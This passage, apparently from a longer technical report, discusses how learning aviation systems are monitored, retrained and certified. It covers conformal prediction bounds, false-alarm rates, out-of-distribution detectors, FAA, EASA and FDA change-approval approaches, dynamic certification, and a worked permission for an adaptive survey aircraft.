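*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the study behind the test-pilot alert, includes a formula for how much protection a mismatch can remove. The highest possible miss rate becomes

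ε + (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1)

Here ε is the intended miss rate, N is the number of unsafe examples, and d is the mismatch, measured as the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With N = 50 and ε = 10%, a d of 0.05 raises the limit to 19.6%, and a d of 0.1 raises it to 28.6%. These are worst cases, but engineers would need many unsafe flights by the new version to measure d accurately.

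If the system learns only between flights, engineers can recalibrate before each release by simulating the new version. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin that grows with the size of the update. Suppose recent data supports a safe distance of 1.5 metres, and the engineers can show that an update will change other people's movements by at most 0.4 metres (invented figures). A distance of 1.9 metres is then valid for the new version. The 0.4 metres is hard to justify because doing so requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the system.

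Other methods give more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these weights are hard to calculate in practice, particularly when each example contains many measurements. Some methods continually adjust the threshold instead, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method guarantees only a long-run average. A monitor could average a 10% miss rate by catching 90 hazards and then missing ten in a row after an update.

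A controller that learns in flight changes too quickly for anyone to recalibrate its monitor after each update. Engineers could instead reset the controller's parameters before every flight, as they would when counting failures, and calibrate the monitor on complete simulated flights in which the controller learns. The same limit on flight length would apply, and the simulator would have to be accurate.

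### How false alarms add up

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because a monitor makes many checks. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the crew will get about one false alarm every 2.8 hours.

If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, the crew will get 360 false alarms for each one. Even if the monitor detects every hazard, only one alarm in 361 will be genuine. To get only one false alarm per hazard, the designers would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3.6 million checks.

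Requiring two alarms in a row probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of false alarms, such as fog or a dirty lens, usually last longer than a second. If half of all false alarms continued into the next check, the crew would still get about 180 false alarms per hazard. They would get only about one for every 28 hazards if errors on successive checks were independent. The requirement would also delay every genuine alarm by a second.

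Frequent false alarms may lead a crew to ignore the monitor. If the alarm automatically triggers a backup controller, false alarms also add risk because the intervention itself can fail. If the mechanism fails once in 10,000 interventions, as in the earlier example, 0.36 false alarms an hour would cause a failure about every 28,000 hours, even if the main controller never made a mistake.

### Does an unfamiliar input mean a likely error?

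An input monitor is useful for safety only if the system makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic images of runways the network had not seen in training. It made an error on 20.2% of them by their strict standard, which required its outline to match the runway closely.

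They compared three monitors. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of visual detail with those of the training images. The third raised an alarm if values inside the network differed from those in correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

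| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The monitors of position and image properties rejected correct results almost as often as wrong ones, so in this test unfamiliarity was a poor indicator of whether the network was right. The monitor inside the network did better but missed 80% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many usable results are not ready for safety-critical systems.

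About 63% of the network's errors occurred on familiar scenes, meaning images that passed both the position check and the image check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen. Engineers may choose the training settings that give a traffic-sign detector its best overall score but leave it unable to recognise one particular sign. That sign is a normal part of the detector's environment, so a monitor for unfamiliar conditions would not be expected to raise an alarm.

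In the opposite case, a network gives correct results on unusual images. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to the test images, the network was still right on 71% of them, but the image monitor rejected 94% of those correct results. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions. That is reasonable if the crew has another way to find the runway, although fog is also when the crew would most want the network's help.

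With the heaviest artificial noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the image monitor rejected every one. The monitor inside the network caught only 6% of those failures, even though it had been the most selective monitor on ordinary images. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning for some kinds of change, but engineers have to test which kinds affect each network.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why better detectors may not solve this. A network learns only the features that help with its own task. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a detector based on its internal features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

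Monitors that rely on a model's confidence have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors with 14 image-recognition models, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters can get worse as the model sees more familiar data, because the uncertainty shrinks for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. Such a monitor therefore may not improve as a learning system gains experience.

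Some evidence favours the detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that they separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones much more easily than from misclassified familiar ones. The detectors often flag misclassified familiar images as unfamiliar, which is a mistake when the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs but helps in detecting classification errors.

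### Monitoring a runway-centreline system

Engineers can work out in advance which conditions cause failures, instead of checking whether an input is unfamiliar. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) does this for a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers.

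A statistical tool chose the conditions for each run of the system in a flight simulator. It concentrated on the boundary between success and failure, where another run would add the most information. With a limit of 40 feet from the centreline, the system performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow was clearly visible in the picture.

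The team also simulated dirt on the lens. A dark spot caused little trouble in much of the image but raised the risk of failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Their monitor uses conventional code to find the blocked area, compares that area with a map of the risky areas, and checks that the blockage persists. It can therefore ignore a harmless spot that a simpler monitor might treat as a failure. It also tolerates brief errors, such as an implausible heading that lasts less than two seconds.

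*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) extended the design to choose between two networks. One performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor would switch to it when dirt covered an area that the other network needed. If neither network was adequate, a conventional fallback would take over. This switching makes the monitor part of a run-time assurance mechanism.

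The two papers explain how to build the monitor, but neither reports how often it missed a failure or raised a false alarm. The risk map applies only to the network it was made for, because the risky areas depend on how that network was trained, so engineers would need to redraw it after retraining. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so 1,000 runs would take 50 hours on one simulator. That is practical before an occasional release, but too slow for a system that engineers retrain every night.

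### The Navy's study of learning after deployment

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues tried to combine monitoring with retraining. They work at a US Navy aircraft research centre and want a camera system that tracks aircraft on carrier decks and keeps learning in service. Their experiments used a much simpler task, recognising digits in small images as the digits rotated.

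Several networks classify each image, and a manager combines their answers according to the trust level it assigns each network. Every network has a reserved set of parameters and an active set that continues to learn. By default, the active set replaces the reserved set only if the active set meets the performance and safety standards and the reserved set fails them. Operators can also allow the replacement when both sets meet the standards but the active set performs better. A human must approve each replacement unless the operators have turned off that requirement. Tests on a fixed set of images check whether the system has forgotten earlier skills.

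One network learned from 80 images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It correctly classified every test image rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. A separate network measured how unfamiliar each image was by trying to reconstruct it, and its reconstruction errors generally grew as the rotation moved away from the training range. These errors are a useful measure of change, but the perfect score at 10 to 20 degrees is another case of a system handling unfamiliar inputs well.

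The results for retraining were mixed. In one set of trials, the images rotated by another 10 degrees at each step, and retraining made no significant difference. In the other set, described as slower, retraining kept accuracy higher well outside the original range if the system also replaced its old training data quickly. But the steps in those trials ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so speed alone may not explain the difference. Each result is an average of only three runs.

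The system could not measure its accuracy on live images because nobody had supplied the correct answers, so it relied on its trust scores. Goodman and colleagues found that these scores were correlated with accuracy, but Li and colleagues show that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when it is shown something new.

Goodman and colleagues planned to move on to images resembling those from carriers' existing cameras, and to test the parts of the system that predict and certify future performance. No published follow-up seems to have done either. *Computer Vision for Carriers* (Goodman, Hing and colleagues, 2023) describes a related prototype, tested on synthetic and real data, that calculates the positions of aircraft on deck from existing camera feeds. It addresses tracking rather than the safety of continued learning.

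### From an alarm to a new version

Engineers can use monitoring in service to guide repeated retraining. When they detect a problem, they record examples, label them with the correct answers and retrain the system. They then compare the new version with the one in service, release it, and roll it back if it performs worse. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on standards, earlier research and expert interviews, recommends monitoring for drift and overseeing retraining throughout a system's life. It finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague.

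Drift can mean that the inputs have changed, as when airports adopt new runway markings. It can also mean that the same input now calls for a different answer, as when a vibration reading that used to be harmless no longer is because the engine has worn. An input monitor can detect the new markings, but engineers can recognise the second change only by finding out what happened to the engine.

**Recording.** Aircraft usually cannot store or transmit all their data. If they save data only when a monitor raises an alarm, they leave out familiar scenes that the system misreads without any sign of uncertainty. Suppose a dangerous error occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and the monitor detects 20% of such errors. The fleet of 200 aircraft described earlier flies 50,000 hours a month, so it would record one example every ten months on average. Saving data from some flights at random would reveal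 common errors that the monitor misses, but it would rarely capture one this infrequent. Engineers therefore also need pilot reports and deliberate searches for errors in simulation.

**Labelling.** Engineers can often work out the right answer for a runway detector after the aircraft lands, using accurate position data. For a tool that predicts when a part will fail, they may have to wait months, and if a mechanic replaces the part because of the prediction, they may never learn whether the prediction was right. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same problem in computer networks, where software predicts congestion and reroutes the traffic, so the predicted congestion never appears. If engineers treat each replaced part as a correct prediction, retraining will reinforce the tool's false alarms. Inspecting the removed parts would give better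 labels.

A system can also label its own data. Goodman and colleagues' design adds images to the training data when the networks are confident of the answer. This saves human effort, but a confident mistake can become a training example and make the next version more likely to repeat it.

Retraining on new data can make a system worse at tasks it previously did well. If a runway detector learns from a summer of clear images, it may get worse at recognising snow-covered runways, and operators will not notice until winter. A fixed test set can catch this only if it includes enough snowy images. In a set of 1,000 images chosen in proportion to normal flying, a condition that occurs once in 1,000 landings would appear about once. Engineers therefore need a separate test set and pass mark for each important condition.

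Before release, the new version can run on the aircraft alongside the old one in a silent comparison. Both receive the same live inputs, but the new version's outputs are only recorded. Suppose the two versions disagree on 5,000 of a million images, and engineers find that the new version was right on 3,500 of them and the old one on 1,500. The new version is better overall, but it has introduced 1,500 new errors. If most of these involve wet runways, the engineers should not release it. The comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make.

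This works better for a system that interprets images than for one that flies the aircraft. As in the first phase of the F-15 flights, a silent controller gets no feedback from its own commands, so engineers still have to test it in simulation and then in controlled flights.

**Release and rollback.** Releasing a version to a few aircraft first limits the harm from a bad update but makes it harder to detect. Ten aircraft in the example fleet would normally have about five disconnections a month. Ten disconnections in a month would be a strong warning, since chance alone would produce at least that many only about 3% of the time. An increase from five to six would be almost no evidence of a problem, so a slightly worse version could pass this stage and reach the whole fleet.

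To roll back reliably, engineers have to restore the old version's alert thresholds, risk maps and limits on internal values along with its parameters, because a monitor calibrated for the new network may miss faults in the old one. The old version may also be unsuited to the conditions that prompted the update. If airports have changed their runway markings, for example, rolling back removes the new version's faults but leaves the system unable to read the markings. Operators may then need to restrict the system's use until engineers have a version that works.

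## Approving a system that will change after approval

Engineers can retrain a faulty system and test the new version, but an airline still needs a regulator's permission to fly it. Under dynamic validation, that permission lasts only while repeated checks show that the system is fit for its purpose.

Regulators could arrange this in three ways. Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a controller with a gain of 5 and later finds that 6 would work better.

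- **Version approval** covers a gain of 5 and nothing else. The manufacturer has to submit the version with a gain of 6 and wait for a decision.
- **Range approval** covers any gain from 4 to 8 that passes tests agreed in advance. The manufacturer runs the tests on a gain of 6 and releases it without asking again.
- **Process approval** covers the rule that sets the gain. The aircraft can move from 5 to 6 during a flight, and nobody tests 6 first.

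Only process approval fits a controller that learns in flight, but it would probably also have to include a permitted range. In the earlier drift example, an update law with a stability proof still raised the gain until the control loop became unstable.

### Why regulators want to freeze the system first

In its roadmap, the FAA accepts version approval for learned systems and leaves process approval to research. A manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the system and deploy the result, provided each new version goes through safety assurance. The agency sees no way to do this for a system that learns as it operates, because the system keeps producing new versions. Engineers would have to show that the learning is safe, or build the safety checks into the environment where the system operates. The FAA warns that such a system could learn something that is inaccurate or does not hold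 in other conditions. It also says learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

One good reason for this caution is that even frozen networks are hard to assess. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran could hide a fault. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test can score 100% and reveal almost nothing. If engineers let a network keep changing before they have a replacement for this measure, they will have to work out both how to measure the thoroughness of their tests and how to assess a changing system.

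Regulators also restrict much smaller changes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis when a manufacturer moves a trained network to a different computing platform, even if the network stays the same. It would be inconsistent not to require one when the network's weights change.

A frozen system can still be improved through new versions. EASA's "W-shaped" process adds a cycle of data collection, training and checking to the usual sequence of design and test. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, propose adding an operations phase, in which engineers respond to data from service by re-evaluating the system and preparing a new version. They acknowledge that the list of requirements would no longer be fixed, and that manufacturers cannot revise aircraft hardware as often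 as software. They also note that in two reports, EASA and the company Daedalean applied the W-shaped process to visual landing and traffic detection but did not work out how to handle changes after certification.

The main drawback of approving each version is delay. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 flight hours, the fleet flies 50,000 hours a month, and assurance of the corrected version takes three months (all invented figures). The fault will appear about 15 times during those three months. The FAA recognises that assurance limits how often a manufacturer can update a system, and it wants methods proportionate to the revision. Until such methods exist, operators can restrict the faulty function or switch it off.

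Freezing a controller that adapts to damage in flight removes its ability to adapt. Defenders of the rule can argue that passengers are no worse off than today, because the aircraft must already meet the safety standard without adaptation. But if learning would save some damaged aircraft, forbidding it would lead to deaths that could have been prevented. Whether freezing is safer depends on how often learning would prevent an accident and how often it would cause one, and the flight trials so far are too few and too mild to settle either question.

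### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The FAA's roadmap is a strategy rather than a set of certification rules. The agency works out the details in issue papers, which record how each applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, covering a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a fault would have little effect, which put it at level D, the second-lowest software level. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the training data and of the conditions in which the network is meant to work. The agreement applies to several FAA equipment standards, but the network it covers does not learn in service.

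EASA began with general guidance instead. It sorts AI applications into Level 1 (assistance to people), Level 2 (teaming between people and AI) and Level 3 (advanced automation). In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed AI rules, which cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and the agency's responses were still pending. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

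120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a secondary summary of the first proposal, lists online learning among the exclusions, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This is consistent with Bezzecchi and colleagues' report that EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers before it enters service. They add that EASA will not yet accept machine learning in items at levels A or B, the two most demanding.

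In June 2026 EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which gives guidance to applicants. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* indicates that the agency was seeking comments on it. Ryan reports that the paper now covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself mean that systems may keep learning in service, because a network can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed in flight. Waller writes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that EASA expects its present phase of work to last until 2027.

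The planned common standard is also unfinished. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The 2025 draft of the first issue covers only offline supervised learning, and only up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE say they excluded online learning to limit risk. They treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, an approach that doesn't allow for a model that could change from one to the other during a flight. The level C limit excludes any system whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, so it would rule out an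 airliner's primary flight controls even with a frozen network. A second issue will cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis in June 2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Process approval would rely even more on evidence about the process, because the deployed model would soon change after being measured.

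By 2024 the FAA had certified no controller that learns in flight, and no civil certification of one appears to have followed in the United States or Europe. CAPA reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI system for detecting traffic might gain certification early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. Such assessment would not by itself allow the system to learn in service. The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, describes uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence, including frozen systems.

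### The case for dynamic certification

Some researchers argue that regulators should not wait until they can settle everything in advance. They propose dynamic certification, in which the regulator keeps a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context, and revises it as evidence arrives. For example, a drone might be allowed to deliver parcels in suburbs but not in city centres.

The proposal has three stages. Engineers first test the system in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of how it could fail. They then try it in the real world under close control and look for situations it handles badly. Finally, they deploy it with heavy monitoring but no restrictions beyond the permitted list. If a later stage reveals a problem, the system goes back to an earlier one.

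The researchers illustrate this with a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its radio link, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Before any flights, the designers assume that the drone is equally likely to lose the link and to regain it at each step. On that assumption, they calculate the drone can complete its mission safely at least about 93% of the time. If tests show the two probabilities differ, the designers recalculate. They might restrict the drone to places where the chance of losing the link is no more than 15%, or fit a better radio. In a city with safe rooftops to land on, the drone can avoid the robot whatever happens to the link, though it might wait on a roof for a very long time.

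The argument for starting narrow and then widening or withdrawing permission rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can specify every relevant condition before the system enters service.
2. Narrow early uses provide evidence about wider ones.
3. Engineers can turn that evidence into limits that an operator can check.
4. The regulator can withdraw permission before much harm occurs.
5. The people exposed first face an acceptable risk.

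Most test pilots would agree that some conditions come as a surprise. The drone example also shows how evidence can be turned into a limit that an operator can check, such as a limit on how often a radio link fails. Such a limit is harder to write for a hazard like an update that confuses the crew.

Safety in early uses is weaker evidence of safety in later ones. Suppose a drone loses its link on 5% of suburban flights and 30% of city flights (invented figures). After 1,000 suburban flights without an accident, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the accident rate per flight. But only about 50 of those flights involved a lost link, so the upper limit on the accident rate after a lost link is about 6%. The accident rate in the city could therefore be as high as 1.7% per flight, nearly six times the limit calculated from all the suburban flights.

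Advocates can reply that this is why they combine testing with a model. Engineers can use the model to identify the lost link as the event that matters, then cause it deliberately to gather evidence faster. That works if the danger after a lost link is the same in both places. If the city has more robots and people on the ground, even the 1.7% is too low. If the drone kept learning in the suburbs, earlier versions than the one that reached the city would also have made most of the flights.

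Permission can also be hard to withdraw. Once airlines have bought aircraft and trained crews around a function, grounding the aircraft is expensive, and the regulator will face pressure to wait for more evidence. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after a second crash had brought the total number of deaths to 346. A regulator can make withdrawal easier by deciding beforehand what will trigger it, making permission expire unless renewed, and requiring that the aircraft remain usable with learning switched off. These measures can't help if the first warning is a fatal accident, but they seem worth having under any form of approval.

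The proposal's advocates compare early use with drug trials, in which regulators let a small number of people take a medicine before approving it more widely. But trial participants consent and may benefit from the drug, while someone who lives under a drone's route may do neither. One reply is that conventional approval also exposes early users to risk, since the first passengers on any new airliner encounter faults that testing missed. A better reply is to begin where almost nobody could be harmed. The FAA's roadmap already recommends gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, and it suggests that level D software may be appropriate on a small drone even where a fault could cause loss of control.

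Flights in empty places are less representative, however, so at some point the regulator has to expose more people in order to learn more.

The FAA and the advocates of dynamic certification agree on starting with low-risk uses and permitting more as experience grows. They differ on whether the system may keep learning as its permitted uses expand. Dynamic certification is more convincing for a frozen version, or one that can change only within tested limits, because the early evidence still applies to the system that moves on to the next stage.

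### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

A regulator deciding whether to widen or withdraw a permission needs to know which parts of the safety argument new evidence affects. An assurance case sets out that argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "this aircraft will exceed its safety limits less than once in 5 million hours", divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A dynamic assurance case keeps some of that evidence linked to operating data.

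Suppose the main claim depends on four others (with invented figures):

- The learning controller needs the backup no more than once in 1,000 hours.
- The backup fails no more than once in 10,000 interventions.
- The monitor detects every approach to a limit in time.
- The limits cover all the important hazards.

As in the earlier example with the same two figures, the aircraft should exceed a limit about once in 10 million hours, which is half the allowed rate. In the first 4,000 hours of service, the backup intervenes ten times instead of the expected four. If the original figure were right, ten or more interventions would happen less than 1% of the time. The best new estimate is one intervention per 400 hours, or one exceeded limit per 4 million hours. That is above the allowed rate, so the main claim has failed, even though no aircraft has exceeded a limit.

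The main benefit of keeping the case up to date is that the operator has a reason to act, before an accident, on a count that might have looked harmless. The operator can also see that the fault lies in the first claim and that there is no new reason to doubt the others.

The same ten interventions do little to support the claim about the backup. A backup that failed once in 100 attempts, 100 times the allowed rate, would still succeed ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Engineers must therefore still rely on the ground tests for that claim.

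Monitor readings are even weaker evidence for the claim that the limits cover the hazards. On the Guardrails flights that lost speed rapidly, a monitor that measured only altitude, position and load would have raised no alarm, and the case would have become stronger while the hazard remained. A monitor could also raise no alarm because it is broken. Engineers can test for that by feeding it false readings that should trigger an alarm, but to find a missing hazard they need pilots' reports, incident investigations and a new review of the argument itself.

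Each piece of evidence also has to be labelled with the system version that produced it, so that after retraining the operator can see which claims no longer have direct support and which tests to repeat.

A computer can safely do some of this updating. It can recalculate a failure rate every night and suspend a function when the rate is too high, because a mistaken suspension usually costs only money, provided the aircraft flies safely without the function. It should not widen a permission automatically, because a run of good results might come from easy weather or a broken monitor. A person should first find out why the figures improved.

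### How medical devices change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than aviation regulators by using a form of range approval. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without submitting another application.

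In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining an image reader on new data or extending it to another make of scanner. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a program that detects lung disease into one that detects heart disease.

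The guidance covers automatic updates, which software makes by itself, as well as changes that people make. The manufacturer must state which kind it plans and whether an update will go to every device or differ between hospitals or patients. In principle, a device could therefore adapt to one hospital's scanner within authorised limits.

In February 2020 the agency authorised software that guides medical staff through an ultrasound examination of the heart, together with a plan for future modifications. It described this early case in its AI action plan of January 2021 and has since authorised plans for other AI devices. A manufacturer that retrains its software twice a year and tests each version can use the same procedure, so an authorised plan does not mean that a device learns while in use.

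A plan's test criteria have to prevent small losses from adding up. Suppose a device detects 90% of tumours, and the plan accepts any update that is no more than one percentage point worse than the previous version. After ten updates the device could detect only 80%, even though every update passed. Comparing each update with the original version or a fixed minimum avoids this.

Civil aviation has a limited counterpart for ordinary changes. US rules let a manufacturer approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, before submitting supporting data. A minor change is one that does not appreciably affect characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or how the aircraft operates. Retraining a flight controller would rarely qualify, because retraining is meant to change how the aircraft flies. Military Aerospace reports that researchers are still developing ways to answer the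 certification questions that retraining raises.

The medical approach would transfer best to systems such as runway detectors, which engineers can test on stored images much as a manufacturer tests a tumour detector on stored scans. A plan for a flight controller would need to include simulated and real flights in its protocol. If the controller learned during flight, the plan would also have to replace the test before each release with limits that the aircraft enforces itself.

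### A permission for an aircraft that learns

The table shows what such a permission might contain, using an invented aircraft and invented figures. The aircraft is a small uncrewed survey plane whose controller learns how effective its elevator and ailerons are. Effectiveness is scaled so that 1.0 is the value measured in flight tests.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Flights of up to two hours over unpopulated land |
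| Permitted parameters | The two effectiveness estimates, while all other software stays fixed |
| Limits | Each estimate stays between 0.7 and 1.3 and changes by at most 0.01 per second |
| Starting point | Both estimates start at 1.0, and the system clears its memory of earlier flights |
| Required tests | Every combination of extreme estimates and extreme real conditions, then full-length flights with learning on |
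| Release authority | A fixed onboard checker in flight, and the regulator for any change to these terms |
| Suspension on one aircraft | An estimate stays at a limit for ten seconds, data goes missing, or the backup intervenes |
| Suspension across the fleet | Any aircraft exceeds a safety limit, or the backup intervenes seven times in a month |
| Expiry | Twelve months, unless the regulator renews the permission |

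The limits determine the tests. The controller divides its commands by the estimated effectiveness of the control surfaces, so an estimate that is too low makes it move them too far. If the true value is 1.3 and the estimate is 0.7, the control loop is 1.86 times as strong as its designers intended. If the values are reversed, it is 0.54 times as strong. Designers commonly require a loop to remain stable when its strength doubles or halves, so a range of 0.7 to 1.3 is just narrow enough. A range of 0.6 to 1.4 would allow a factor of 2.33, and the manufacturer would need to redesign the controller before requesting that range.

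Three estimates and three true values for each kind of surface give 81 combinations, or 405 simulated tests across five airspeeds. The team can then fly a selection of these with the estimates held fixed, starting near 1.0 and building up to the extremes.

The team also has to test estimates that move back and forth at the maximum rate, because a loop that is stable at every fixed value can become unstable when the value changes quickly. Two-hour runs with a steady disturbance should end with a jolt to expose any slow drift of the kind described earlier.

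Under the rate limit, an estimate takes 30 seconds to move from 1.0 to 0.7. If the elevator suddenly lost 30% of its effect, the loop would start at 0.7 times its intended strength, so the aircraft would respond sluggishly but stay within the tested range while the controller learned. The permission does not cover greater damage.

In flight, the onboard checker accepts or rejects each update without human involvement. The regulator therefore mainly has to decide whether to trust the checker, which must be simple enough to verify and must not learn. Anyone who wanted to start flights at 1.1 instead of 1.0, or to fly over a town, would need to go back to the regulator.

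When the system suspends learning on one aircraft, it returns both estimates to 1.0 and the aircraft flies home. Returning to 1.0 is the worse choice if the elevator really has lost half its effect, because it leaves the loop at half strength, whereas holding the estimate at 0.7 would leave it at 71% of full strength. But if a faulty sensor caused the low estimate, holding it at 0.7 would make the loop on a healthy aircraft 43% too strong. The permission uses 1.0 because that version has the most test evidence, and the team has to test the sudden return to 1.0 as well.

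The fleet trigger involves a similar choice. If 20 aircraft fly a total of 1,000 hours a month and need the backup once every 500 hours, there will be two interventions in an average month. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about 0.5% of months, so a threshold of seven would rarely cause a false suspension. But if an unforeseen condition tripled the rate, that threshold would be reached in only 39% of months, and detection would take two or three months on average. A threshold of five would detect the change in the first month 71% of the time, but it would cause a false suspension about once every 19 months. The regulator might accept the higher threshold over unpopulated land, and could require the lower one before letting the aircraft fly near people.

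After a year the fleet would have flown 12,000 hours. If no aircraft had exceeded a safety limit, the failure-free formula would rule out a rate of more than about one exceedance per 4,000 hours, at 95% confidence. That could support another year over unpopulated land and perhaps some flights over farmland, but flights over a town would need much more evidence.
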